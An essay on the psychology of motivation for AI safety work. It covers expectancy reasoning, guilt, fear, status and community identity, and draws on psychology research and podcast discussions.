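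This is good reasoning for choosing between safety projects, because worlds where safety work makes no difference can't affect which project is best. It is less reliable for deciding whether to do safety work at all, because other kinds of work have value in those worlds too. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that safety work matters. If it does, theirs would achieve 100 units of good, and otherwise nothing. Work on malaria would achieve 15 units in either case. Safety work achieves only 10 units on average, so this person should choose malaria work unless they come to think the chance is above 15%. Someone who considers only the worlds where safety work matters would compare 100 with 15 and wrongly choose safety work.

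Rodriguez offers her method as something that helps her cope, and it suits people who have already made the comparison. She assumes only that some effort could help, so she avoids assuming that one particular unlikely scheme will succeed, a mistake that worries both Yudkowsky and Ladish.

Her guest, Spencer Greenberg, founded ClearerThinking.org, a website about psychology and decision-making. He told her that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone who isn't certain has something to hope for and work on. He is right about certainty, but few people are literally certain, and someone who puts the chance of doom at 99% may still feel quite hopeless. Greenberg thinks people can feel hope without a high probability of success. That is probably true of some people, but the formula suggests they will find it easier to feel hope when the goal is nearer.

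### Starting before hope returns

Greenberg also recommends borrowing from behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that addresses what people do before what they believe. Depressed people tend to stop doing things they enjoy or find meaningful, which makes them feel worse, so they do even less. A therapist asks them to list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they would enjoy each one now, and then do it and rate it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted, which can break the cycle. Greenberg says people can often feel much better without first settling whether anything matters.

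He calls it one of the most effective treatments for depression. It is well established, but that doesn't show it works for despair about AI. Someone who has stopped seeing friends and cooking proper meals may well find AI less hopeless once they start again. But if someone enjoys life and has concluded from the evidence that alignment is impossible, the treatment would have nothing to correct and shouldn't change their estimate.

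Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped. But the survey covered people who work in these fields, so it would mostly have missed anyone who tried the work, felt worse and left.

Predicting and then checking is also useful for people who aren't depressed. Someone who thinks they could contribute nothing could choose a weekend task, such as replicating the main result of a published safety paper, and write down beforehand how far they expect to get. They can use the result to adjust the part of their expectancy that depends on their own ability, but not to judge whether the research matters.

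### When doing something else is reasonable

Some people argue that a very pessimistic person should leave AI safety. They reason that if the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think, people can do hardly anything about it, and the rational response is to find other worthwhile work. Anyone who does safety work has to assume that they can learn from some feedback on the problem, which limits how pessimistic they can consistently be. At least one person has reportedly left for reasons like these.

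The argument is sound for someone whose pessimism covers every approach. They could do good by treating malaria or teaching children, and have no reason to feel ashamed. They also have reason to be careful about whose optimism they trust. *Optimism, AI risk, and EA blind spots* says that effective altruism has a strong cultural bias towards believing that any problem can be solved. People who think a problem is hopeless also tend to stop working on it, so those who remain will sound more hopeful, on average, than the whole group of people who have looked into it.

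Often, though, the pessimism covers only one approach. MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with despair about alignment, kept working, but announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on (MIRI, 2024). In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful about other approaches. Before leaving, a discouraged researcher could ask whether they have given up on AI safety or only on their own part of it.

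### From intention to action

People who expect to make a difference and intend to start may still not start. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that had strengthened a randomly assigned group's intention to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of untreated people, and did more than about 64% of them.

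Studies that only compare people's intentions with their later behaviour make the link look stronger. McDermott (2016) gives an average correlation of 0.53, which means intentions account for 28% of the variance in behaviour. Such studies can't show that intentions caused the behaviour, since someone with free evenings and a supportive family may both intend more and do more.

Steel and König's formula offers one reason why intentions fail. Imagine that in December someone decides to spend June writing a safety paper, which will be worth 10 to them when they finish it the following December. The alternative is a holiday in June, worth 5. If they are sure of both and have an impulsiveness of 0.5, the scores in December are

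paper: 10 / (1 + 0.5 × 12) ≈ 1.4

holiday: 5 / (1 + 0.5 × 6) = 1.25

They sincerely intend to write the paper. By June, the paper is six months away and scores 2.5, while the holiday is available immediately and scores 5. They go on holiday, though they haven't changed their mind about AI or about how much either option is worth. Steel and König give the similar example of an employee who plans to save a bonus and then spends it.

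It may help to form an implementation intention, which is a plan that ties a specific action to a specific moment, such as "When I finish lunch on Saturday, I will open the fellowship form and answer the first question." The person no longer has to decide when to start, and the first step is near and easy. Prestwich (2015) covers these plans in a chapter on health behaviour. Filling in a form is much like booking a medical check-up, so the technique should carry over to applications. Leaving a career is a much bigger step and takes more than a day. The plan also won't help someone who has never intended to work on AI safety, because it helps people carry out a decision they have already made.

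A determined applicant still needs someone to hire them. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team. He thought the company was keen to hire more, but that few great researchers were working on the problem. Those figures are old, and a shortage of great researchers doesn't make it much easier for a beginner to get hired. An organisation can struggle to fill a senior post and still turn away hundreds of junior applicants because it has nobody to train them.

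For someone outside the field, expectancy therefore has to include the chance of getting in. If the researcher in the first example had only a 10% chance of being hired to do her project, her 2% expectancy would fall to 0.2% and her score from 0.15 to 0.015. Rejections are also quick and clear, unlike most feedback in AI safety. Those who do get in may find only short contracts, which add further strain. An outsider can start more easily with a goal that doesn't depend on an employer, such as doing a small project in the evenings or volunteering for an existing one.

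Applicants can also be too pessimistic about their overall chances. If each application has a 3% chance of success and the results are independent, 30 applications give about a 60% chance of at least one offer. In practice the results are not independent, because the same missing skill can hurt every application. After ten rejections, finding out what was missing makes more sense than sending another twenty applications.

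## Fear, guilt, self-interest and curiosity as motives

Someone who thinks they can help with AI safety, and has found a job or an evening project, still needs the motivation to work on it every day. A member of an effective altruism forum asked people working on existential risks what motivates them day to day. The member suggested curiosity, a deeply felt fear or hope about the outcome, and social motives such as wanting status or enjoying work in a group.

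Only a handful of people answered, and one of them didn't work on these risks, so the answers show a range of motives but not how common each one is. One person said their motivation was 5% concern for the consequences, 45% curiosity and 50% status, then admitted to "sort of joking". More seriously, they believed the research was important, and on an ordinary day they worked because they had already decided to. When they occasionally lost motivation, they thought about the stakes and about people they respected who had told them the work mattered. Another was perhaps a quarter of the way to feeling emotionally driven to prevent the worst AI failures, and wanted to depend less on social motives they didn't fully endorse. A third worried about suffering on an astronomical scale, and thought that campaigning and donating to prevent it probably also reduced their own risk of ending up in some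 kind of hell.

In *Why I find longtermism hard, and what keeps me motivated*, Hutchinson (2021) accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a moral priority. But her emotional attachment is still to people in poor countries who die of preventable diseases, because she worked on that problem when she first came across effective altruism. Choosing speculative work over bed nets feels to her "uncomfortably like gambling with the lives of others".

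A team she respects and doesn't want to let down helps her most from day to day. She expects this would work even in an ordinary company whose staff didn't share her values. She also debates which problems matter most, and she has promised 10% of her income to the organisations she thinks do the most good. She usually gives a little more, some of it to a malaria charity, because she hates the idea of doing nothing about poverty. She has mixed feelings about picturing a future disaster, since there are many possible disasters and dwelling on one could distort her decisions. When she is really struggling, she reminds herself that she would send a bed net to protect a baby who hadn't been conceived yet.

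Hutchinson finds it encouraging that the most pressing problems have little emotional pull on her. She reasons that if they felt urgent, more people would already be working on them. That is a good reason not to worry about a lack of feeling. But she would also feel little about a problem that didn't matter, so she can't use this reasoning to judge whether she has chosen well.

### Wanting to and having to

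Hutchinson's colleagues, her promise and her concern for future people all keep her working, but psychologists would expect them to affect her differently. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, classify motives by how far a person has made them their own. They call motivation controlled when it comes from outside pressure or from pressure people put on themselves through guilt or pride, and autonomous when it comes from interest or from values they endorse.

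*Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues, 2021) combined 124 samples of employees to see how each kind of motive relates to work and wellbeing. The table applies the categories to an imaginary researcher writing a safety report.

| Kind of motive | Why she writes the report | Burnout and distress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (controlled) | Her funder expects it | Higher | Slightly better |
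| Introjected (controlled) | She would feel guilty if she didn't | Higher | Better |
| Identified (autonomous) | She thinks the report matters | Lower | Better, with the strongest link |
| Intrinsic (autonomous) | She finds the question absorbing | Lower, with the strongest link for burnout | Better |

Enjoying the work was also the best predictor of whether people intended to quit, the closest measure of persistence in these data. Valuing the work predicted performance better than enjoying it did. Van den Broeck and colleagues suggest this is because a sense of meaning helps people get through tedious or stressful tasks. Employees who saw no reason to do their jobs generally fared worse than those who worked for rewards or to avoid punishment.

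The kinds of motivation together accounted for 40% of the differences in engagement, but only 1% of the differences in absence from work. These are correlations, and the analysis left out experiments, so it can't show whether the motivation or the outcome came first. For example, a researcher who is burning out for other reasons may well stop enjoying her work.

Deci and Ryan think people become more autonomously motivated when they feel that they act by choice, are good at what they do, and are connected to others. They call these the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-determination theory in the workplace*, report that people whose work meets these needs tend to perform better and feel better. They also cite evidence that programmes designed to support the needs improve motivation, which better indicates cause and effect. Hutchinson's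 team clearly meets her need for relatedness. Competence is harder to feel in AI safety because feedback is scarce.

### Fear

Public health campaigners have tried for decades to frighten people into better habits, and researchers still disagree about whether this works. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the main US public health agency favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Critics say such messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, while defenders say they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

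According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described in 1953 how people defend themselves against frightening messages. People stop paying attention, become hostile to whoever is frightening them, or forget and play down what they heard. Someone who changes the subject whenever AI comes up may be bored, or may be defending themselves against fear.

The extended parallel process model may explain why fear sometimes works. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* outlines it, people judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them, and then whether they can do anything about it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, distinguishes "danger control", in which people take the step that would protect them, from "fear control", in which they deal with the feeling instead, for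 example by rejecting the message.

A vaccination campaign can give people the address of a clinic, but no equally simple step protects anyone from AI. A speaker who frightens an audience without offering it something useful to do will therefore probably produce fear control. Even for vaccines, there is little evidence that fear changes what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study, on tetanus, checked whether people went on to have the vaccine, and it found that adding fear to the information made no difference.

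Frightened people who find something to do may become anxious about the task instead. One person grew increasingly anxious about extinction over about a year from March 2023. They now report being "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't", but the anxiety is about talking to people and preparing presentations, which is probably an improvement.

Fear suits short emergencies better than long careers. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* mentions people who have put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI is an emergency. Someone whose house is on fire is right to skip lunch, but someone facing a five-year emergency still has to eat. Spencer Greenberg made the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that an athlete who cares only about winning at the Olympics still rests, because constant strain leads to injury.

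Greenberg also warned against following every piece of AI news. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly, always after checking obsessively that the weather is perfect. After each safe landing, he concludes that flying is safe if he checks the weather, so he stays afraid. Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that flying is pretty safe and existential risks are not, but added that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a frightening article only reminds readers of a danger they already knew about. Anyone whose work depends on the news can choose a few good sources and ignore the rest.

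### Alarm that keeps itself going

One rationalist argues that fear of AI can work like an addiction. His own fear was at its worst in 2015 and 2016, and ended in a breakdown and what he calls a brush with severe depression and suicide. He thinks many people who fear AI have a pain unrelated to AI. Thinking hard about AI distracts them from the pain but doesn't remove it, so they keep returning to the subject, much as a drinker returns to alcohol. They also alarm the people around them, who pick up the same habit.

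He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, but he thinks anyone whose heart races at the thought of it is misjudging their situation. A racing heart prepares the body to fight or flee, and nothing anyone does about AI in the next few minutes will save them. He advises people who feel this fear to pause when it comes, notice for a few seconds what it feels like in the body, and then carry on. He also believes that people who haven't dealt with their fear will make the problem worse by working on it.

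Some readers were grateful. One had spent a lot of time brooding about AI strategy as an escape, and said that learning to stop was a key step towards making progress on the problem. Others believed that AI would probably wipe out humanity but didn't recognise themselves in the description at all. One of them had worried about being too calm, so they tried picturing doom to test whether the belief was real, and felt something closer to meditative sadness than to panic.

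Another reader challenged the argument about minutes with the case of a prisoner who can survive a few days without water, locked in a room whose door opens with a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one a second takes almost 28 hours. No particular minute decides whether the prisoner lives, but it would be foolish not to hurry. Someone replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help, since the task calls for patience. That seems right, but it means granting that a person can see an urgent danger accurately and act on it quickly without panicking.

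The essay's main weakness is how it treats objections. It says the wish to hear what should be done about the real AI problem comes from the addiction, so a reader can hardly disagree without appearing to confirm the diagnosis. One critic observed that the same argument would work against caring about a baseball team. The essay's advice to recover first is also too strict. As another reader replied, people who were still struggling with their emotions did almost all of the good and important work in history, and people can get stuck working endlessly on their traumas.

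A more modest version of the claim is plausible. People who felt much the same terror about something else before they heard of AI have reason to suspect that AI is not the whole cause. One reader knew two people whose consuming fear for the environment kept them from addressing what seemed to be ordinary anxiety or depression. Another had dreaded nuclear war and environmental collapse long before AI was a serious worry, and eventually traced the dread to a fear of dying. A reader proposed testing the broader claim by giving an alarmed group and a calm group the same research problem, but nobody seems to have done so.

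### Guilt

Greenberg accepts that guilt works for many people. He borrows the terms "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel" from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel is being harsh with oneself, which often produces results but causes great psychological strain and may lead to burnout. Clean fuel is any motive without that strain, such as excitement about a project or the company of a collaborator.

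The employee data fit this description fairly well. People who worked to avoid guilt or to feel proud were more distressed, but they performed better and were more engaged and satisfied with their jobs. Scores on questionnaires that asked only about avoiding feelings such as guilt and shame were more strongly linked with burnout than scores on those that also asked about pride. The link with burnout was weaker in Eastern countries than in Western ones, so guilt may be less harmful in some cultures.

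Nate Soares, posting as So8res, began a series of essays on guilt with *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015). He describes people who binge on television, feel awful, and turn the feeling into a burst of work the next day, and others who feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse from exhaustion. He finds guilt "both unhealthy and inefficient" and says it is common among effective altruists. More than half of the respondents to Greenberg's survey reported guilt.

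In *Don't steer with guilt*, Soares calls guilt a tool "that works by not occurring". A parking fine works the same way, when drivers park legally to avoid it. A driver who pays the fine every day loses money and still parks in the wrong place. Similarly, a researcher who goes to bed feeling guilty every night suffers the guilt without getting its benefit.

This is easy to do in AI safety because there is always more work to do. One person talked with a few hundred people as they began to take the most extreme AI scenarios seriously, and found that some agonised over buying a hot cocoa because the money might help save the world.

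The best argument for guilt is that people learn from it. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues think that a key function of emotions is to give people feedback on what they have done. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* uses their example of a driver who overtakes dangerously near a bend, feels afraid, and forms a rule against doing it again. A researcher who feels guilty about returning a colleague's draft late can likewise learn to start earlier. But if she feels guilty because AI is still dangerous, she has no particular act to avoid next time. When people say they need guilt in order to learn, Soares replies that they aren't learning if the same failure keeps happening.

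Soares separately discusses a vague, listless guilt, like that of someone who plays video games all day and suspects that there must be more to life. People who are convinced about AI risk but do nothing may often feel it. He finds it mostly in people who believe that they can't matter or that nobody can, and he doubts that willpower will remove it. He suggests they explore their suspicion until they either find something worth working towards or discover that nothing is missing.

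The introduction to Soares's series *Replacing Guilt* recommends replacing guilt with a habit of looking at the available actions and taking whichever seems most likely to lead to a good future. This is a sensible way to choose between actions, but it assumes that the person already wants the good future enough to act. Someone prone to guilt could also feel guilty about not choosing the best action. Soares relies on his own experience and gives no figures on how many people have managed to replace guilt or how their work changed afterwards.

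### Self-interest

Kat Woods finds AI safety motivating partly because she doesn't have to choose between helping others and helping herself. When she worked on animal welfare, the benefits went to the animals. But a misaligned superintelligence could kill her and everyone she loves, and a good one might cure her illnesses or even make her immortal.

A self-interested person has good reason to want somebody to solve the problem, but little reason to spend a career on it. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, but it lowers her own chance of dying by only one in a million. If she cares about ten other people as much as herself, she still saves only about 0.00001 of a life within that group. Installing a smoke alarm might protect them more, and they would be just as safe if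 someone else did the research.

Self-interest could even lead someone to oppose caution. An 80-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing might have reason to prefer a hasty project to a careful one. Suppose the careful project has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and she has a 40% chance of living to see it finished. The hasty project would finish now, with a 30% chance of killing everyone. Her chance of reaching the cure is 38% with the careful project (0.40 × 0.95) and 70% with the hasty one, so she benefits from haste even though it exposes everyone else to six times the risk.

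Self-interest is probably more useful for making the danger feel real. A threat to one's own children is far easier to picture than the loss of a distant future. If a parent thinks protecting her children is one of the best reasons to do safety work, her motivation is autonomous even though she is afraid. But the fear can also lead people to care more about their own survival than about helping others, as happened to Nathan Barnard.

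### Curiosity and status

Curiosity has advantages as a motive, since people who enjoy their work tend to feel better and think less about leaving. But curious researchers may choose problems for their interest rather than their usefulness. Suppose a researcher would put 30 good hours a week into a fascinating project but only ten into a dull one. If the dull project does twice as much good per hour, the fascinating one still does more good overall, by 30 to 20. If the dull project does ten times as much good per hour, it does more good overall, by 100 to 30. Usefulness should usually count for more than interest, because the usefulness of research projects may vary far more than the hours a researcher can work.

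The person who asked the forum question mentioned curiosity about areas that people endorse. A researcher can apply this idea by listing projects she thinks are useful, then choosing the one that interests her most. She will still need another motive for the boring parts, such as checking data or documenting code. Her belief in the project could help there, given the finding that valuing work predicts performance better than enjoying it.

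The desire for status is harder to admit. Rodriguez had told herself that she wanted to work harder purely to do more good, but when she thought about it, she noticed that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think she was a good student. Greenberg said that members of a community that values hard work can end up competing over who pushes themselves hardest, even past the point where anyone admires it. People can also compete over worry. A reader of the essay on fear as an addiction described friends who proclaim the end of the world each time a new AI model comes out, as though the most worried person must be the cleverest.

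Whether the desire for status leads people to useful work depends on what their colleagues admire. Because AI safety researchers get so little feedback on what works, their reputations may depend on originality or on the opinions of a few well-known people. A careful replication of an experiment could be very useful but bring little recognition.

Status may not make people happy either. Gagné and colleagues report that people who pursue wealth, fame or a good image tend to have lower wellbeing, and that achieving those goals is unrelated to wellbeing. People who pursue personal growth, close relationships or service to their community tend to have higher wellbeing. Hutchinson's wish not to let her colleagues down is a social motive too, but it depends more on the people she works with than on fame. Some people also want to be special, which has more to do with their identity than with their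 reputation.

A researcher who suspects her own motives can ask herself whether she would still choose her project if nobody ever learned she had done it. If she wouldn't, the project may still be worthwhile, but she should ask someone who gains nothing from it whether it is useful.

### Replacing a motive that works

People have good reason to hesitate before giving up fear or guilt. Greenberg thinks many of them learned when young that being hard on themselves improved their performance, and they worry that they would achieve nothing without it. The employee data suggest that this worry has some basis, since people with no motivation did worse on the whole than people under pressure. Someone who stops feeling guilty before finding another reason to work may stop working.

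Greenberg therefore recommends small experiments on things that don't matter much. Rodriguez asked how she could learn about a subject when her main motive was fear that people would judge her for not knowing it. He told her to look for another reason to learn it, and added that there might not be one, which would also be worth knowing. If the subject interests her, she could plan a project around the part she likes, even if it isn't the fastest way to learn. A safety researcher could try this with one paper she has been avoiding, in a week without a deadline, and see whether she gets as much done as when she is afraid.

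## Identity and belonging

One person describing their daily motives on the Effective Altruism Forum said that on an ordinary day they worked because they had already decided to. After a few years, someone who has made that decision can come to see themselves as an AI safety researcher and stop comparing the field with other careers. Most of their friends may be AI safety researchers too, and leaving would take a lot of explaining.

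Luisa Rodriguez felt a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, and therapists who treat people working on these risks told her that this is common. She had learned something that seemed important and true but that few others took seriously, and the ideas were as enjoyable as a good science-fiction novel. Spencer Greenberg, her guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that special knowledge about the fate of the world attracts people in many fields, and that sharing it connects them to a community.

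As people get more involved in AI safety, some start giving things up for it. Some students run their university's AI safety group as though it were a full-time job and do the minimum needed to stay enrolled. Other people drop out, leave stable careers or move across the country. After giving up that much, a person will probably find it hard to see the work as something they are only trying out.

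### Moral identity

Moral identity is how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. Suppose a woman with a strong moral identity believes that a good person in her position would work on AI safety. Giving up that work would feel like betraying herself, even in a month when it bores her and the danger doesn't frighten her. Rodriguez felt something similar when she decided to have a child. Part of her wanted to work 80-hour weeks because that seemed the most moral thing to do. She thinks that part of her would have kept believing she was a bad person if she hadn't first given its concerns a full hearing.

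*Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. Moral identity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in behaviour. If both follow bell curves, someone with a stronger moral identity than average has about a 57% chance of behaving better than average, compared with 50% by chance.

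The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, perhaps because people who like to think of themselves as moral also remember their behaviour as better than it was. It was lowest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or "primed" it (brought it to mind before people had a chance to act). Priming experiments come closest to testing cause and effect, so their weak results are a reason for caution about claiming that moral identity causes moral action. Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do.

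Moral identity has a similar link with emotion. Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019), in *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, found that it correlated at 0.38 with the moral emotions people say they generally have, but at only 0.24 with those they report at a particular moment. Moral identity may predict how people think they generally feel better than it predicts how they feel at a given time.

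People can also satisfy a moral identity without working on AI. A paediatrician or a foster parent has plenty of evidence of being a good person. Good deeds don't always lead to more good deeds. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe experiments in which people who had just behaved well sometimes kept doing so and sometimes behaved worse. After three years in AI safety, one person may conclude that the work defines her, and another that she has done her share.

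### Identity and protest

Psychologists have also studied people's sense of belonging to a group, mostly in research on protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results from studies of groups with a shared grievance to compare how well three things predicted collective action, such as signing a petition or joining a demonstration.

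| What people felt or believed | Correlation with action, all measures | With intentions only | With behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| They belong to the group (identity) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| The group suffers an injustice | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The group can change things together (efficacy) | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Identity had the strongest link with what people did, although the differences were small. Identifying with a movement, or as an activist, predicted action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group itself (0.43 against 0.34). Anger or resentment about an injustice also correlated more strongly with action than the judgement alone that something was unfair (0.49 against 0.34). One would expect about the same difference between people who are moved by an argument and people who merely accept it.

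Some of the groups had a grievance about a single decision, such as a rise in tuition fees, while others faced a disadvantage built into society. Perceived injustice and efficacy predicted action less well when the disadvantage was built in, but identity predicted it equally well for both kinds of group. A career in AI safety is more like a long struggle than a dispute over fees, so identity may be a more lasting motive for it than anger or confidence.

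Identity may also strengthen the other two motives. In the 27 samples that measured everything, van Zomeren and colleagues estimated a direct link of 0.21 between identity and action. Identity also had a link of 0.26 with injustice and 0.19 with efficacy, and each of those had a link of 0.28 with action. Added together, these give

0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34

In this model, people who feel part of a group are angrier on its behalf and think it is more capable, and these two effects account for more than a third of the total. A researcher who thinks she has a 2% chance of making a difference might therefore become more hopeful if she joins a team and starts to think about what the team can do.

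Most of this evidence is correlational, and marching with a group could itself make someone identify with it more. In studies whose design allowed conclusions about causes, the average correlation between identity and collective action was 0.30, compared with 0.41 in the rest, though that gap could be chance. In *Testing the Social Identity Model of Collective Action Longitudinally*, Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2020) noted that nobody had tested the model's causal claims by following people over time. Researchers have since surveyed Poles three times after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and found that identifying with the cause followed from willingness to act for Ukrainians and did not lead to it. Stronger moral convictions and friendships with Ukrainians preceded that willingness. Becker and Tausch likewise argue that what activists experience during a protest shapes their identities.

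Most AI safety work isn't protest, and the people who do it mostly don't belong to a wronged group, so the findings fit a protest organiser like Elliot Callender better than someone who tests language models. Still, a newcomer who doesn't feel like "an AI safety person" can start anyway, since the feeling may well come from doing the work.

### Friends who expect you to turn up

In *A unique motivational profile for activists?*, Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,343 people, including American activists against police violence, Israeli activists against the occupation, and Americans who sympathised with the protests against police violence but mostly did not join them. For sympathisers, identity, anger, efficacy and moral conviction were enough to explain who was willing to protest. For activists, the number of activist friends they had and how often those friends invited them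 to take part also helped explain it.

Activists who felt "empowerment", a feeling that comes from acting together and doesn't require confidence in winning, also tended to be more willing to act. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* describes something similar among protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey. Believing that protest would build a movement mattered more to them than believing it would achieve its political aims.

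Pliskin and colleagues measured intentions rather than actions, and keen protesters may choose activist friends. But the findings suggest how people can keep going in AI safety when they expect to fail and get almost no feedback. Even if nobody notices whether the chance of a catastrophe has fallen, a colleague waiting for a draft on Friday will notice if it doesn't arrive.

### Living inside the field

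In the San Francisco Bay Area, a person can work, live, and spend evenings and weekends with other people in AI safety. One person spent the summer of 2026 this way at Constellation, a shared office for people from many of the main organisations. They were mostly glad of it, because colleagues who understand why you care make an unusual career much less lonely. But the summer changed which career choices seemed reasonable to them, and probably other things they hadn't noticed. A colleague was bothered to find that he had picked up gestures and a way of speaking from people around him, and that someone else could tell whom they came from.

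Greenberg lives in New York, where people talk about AI a lot less than in the Bay Area. On visits to the Bay Area, he has been shocked that he couldn't have a single conversation about anything but AI, even at social events.

Transformer reports that a Bay Area safety researcher will almost certainly have close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. These ties affect who gets recruited and who hears about the work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

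Transformer mainly warns that people in a circle as small as AI safety's will mistake groupthink for truth. It acknowledges that academics marry each other too, and that a small field few outsiders took seriously was bound to become close. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which pays for much of AI safety work.

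Suppose someone puts the chance that a research agenda is worthless at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Five friends then tell her that it is worthless, and each is twice as likely to believe this if the agenda is worthless than if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, she should double the odds five times, to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If all five got the view from the same person over lunch, she should double them only once, to 1 to 2, or about 33%. She hears five opinions in either case, and she may not know which case she is in.

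### Family and old friends

In Greenberg's survey of people working on AI and other large problems, 28% reported relationship difficulties connected to their work and 32% reported loneliness or isolation. Only about 13% raised either problem when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words, so these usually aren't the worst problems they face. Therapists told Rodriguez that patients' friends and relatives sometimes see them as alarmists or think they have joined a cult.

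Greenberg advised against trying to win the argument. A person can instead tell a sceptical friend that they have to think about AI all day and find it disturbing, and most friends can sympathise with that without sharing the belief. Rodriguez suspected that some of her friends would just think she had gone a bit mad. Greenberg conceded that they might, but thought they could very likely connect with something about her experience.

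Relatives, friends and former colleagues may also object to something other than the belief that AI is dangerous, and another argument about AI does not address those objections. A parent can believe the danger is real and still think their child is crazy to drop out of university over it. An old friend can respect the work but find the person doing it more intense and harder to talk to than before. Former colleagues can take AI risk seriously but think the organisations working on it are amateurish.

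People who change careers in their thirties or forties often have more to lose, such as a spouse's job, children's schools or a city they like. They can also compare the field with other workplaces, and may notice oddities that someone who joined at nineteen does not. The person who spent the summer at Constellation planned to interview AI safety workers and some of their relatives and friends about these relationships. This person said they would be less worried if the first ten interviews showed that most relationships were fine.

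### Wanting to be special

Rodriguez told Greenberg, with some embarrassment, that part of her guilt comes from feeling special. She likes the idea that she might be one of a few people who can affect whether humanity solves these problems. It makes her ambitious, but it also makes her feel that any evening off could be the one that mattered, so she works very hard for a while and then crashes. She thinks it would be more accurate to say that she is playing a part, though not an enormous one, and that a few extra hours this week won't save the world.

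She works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to be ambitious because ambitious careers tend to do more good. She couldn't see how to become humbler for her own sake without working against that message.

Her humbler picture is accurate. If 3,000 people work on AI safety and contribute equally, three extra hours on top of her 40 add 0.0025% to the field's effort. Even if she contributed as much as a hundred of her colleagues, those hours would add only about 0.25%. But this calculation won't necessarily comfort somebody who already feels guilty about resting, because 0.0025% could still represent many lives. If the whole field lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average, her three hours account for 2,000 of them.

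Greenberg wouldn't start with the specialness either. He would ask whether she has broken any moral standard she accepts, since hardly anyone thinks people have a duty to work 80 hours a week. He would also ask how much guilt she would choose to feel if she could set it with a dial, a thought experiment he takes from the psychologist David Burns. When she tried this with fear, she immediately said she would turn it far down, but not to zero.

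He likes to feel special too, and thinks this feeling frees some people to attempt something great. The danger is that they start to care about who gets the credit. He imagines three people knocking each other over to be the one who saves a drowning child. In AI safety, a researcher who wants credit might start a new organisation when joining an existing one would do more good.

### When disagreements become personal

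People who agree that AI is dangerous can still fall out over the details. Some expect superintelligent AI in two years, others in twenty. Some think safety researchers should work at companies like OpenAI, while others think this makes the danger worse. People who believe everyone's life is at stake may see a friend's choice of employer as helping to end the world. Therapists told Rodriguez that differences like these have left some patients unable to relate to some of their closest friends.

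She contrasted this with climate change. Some of her family may think it is a greater threat to humanity's survival than she does, but the disagreement doesn't trouble her much. AI is different because it shapes her work and how she sees the world, and has become part of who she is.

Greenberg recommends asking a friend why they do what they do, because people tend to assume bad motives when the friend probably wants to help and disagrees about the facts. This is good advice for keeping a friend, and people can stay friends with someone they think is making a serious mistake. But asking doesn't settle the dispute, because a well-meaning person can do harm, and a large salary can influence what someone believes without their noticing.

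### Excitement and obligation

Two people with the same job and the same friends can belong to the AI safety field for very different reasons. In an online debate about whether the culture of alignment research is broken, one participant was less worried about people who don't yet seem good enough at the work but are excited by it and will stick with it for years. They may improve, and it's good if they find the work fulfilling. The participant worried more about people who feel no excitement and join out of a vague sense of obligation, because angst pushes them into careers that don't suit them, and creative research probably needs some enthusiasm. Another participant thought that anyone who is completely unexcited is probably in the wrong job, however competent they are.

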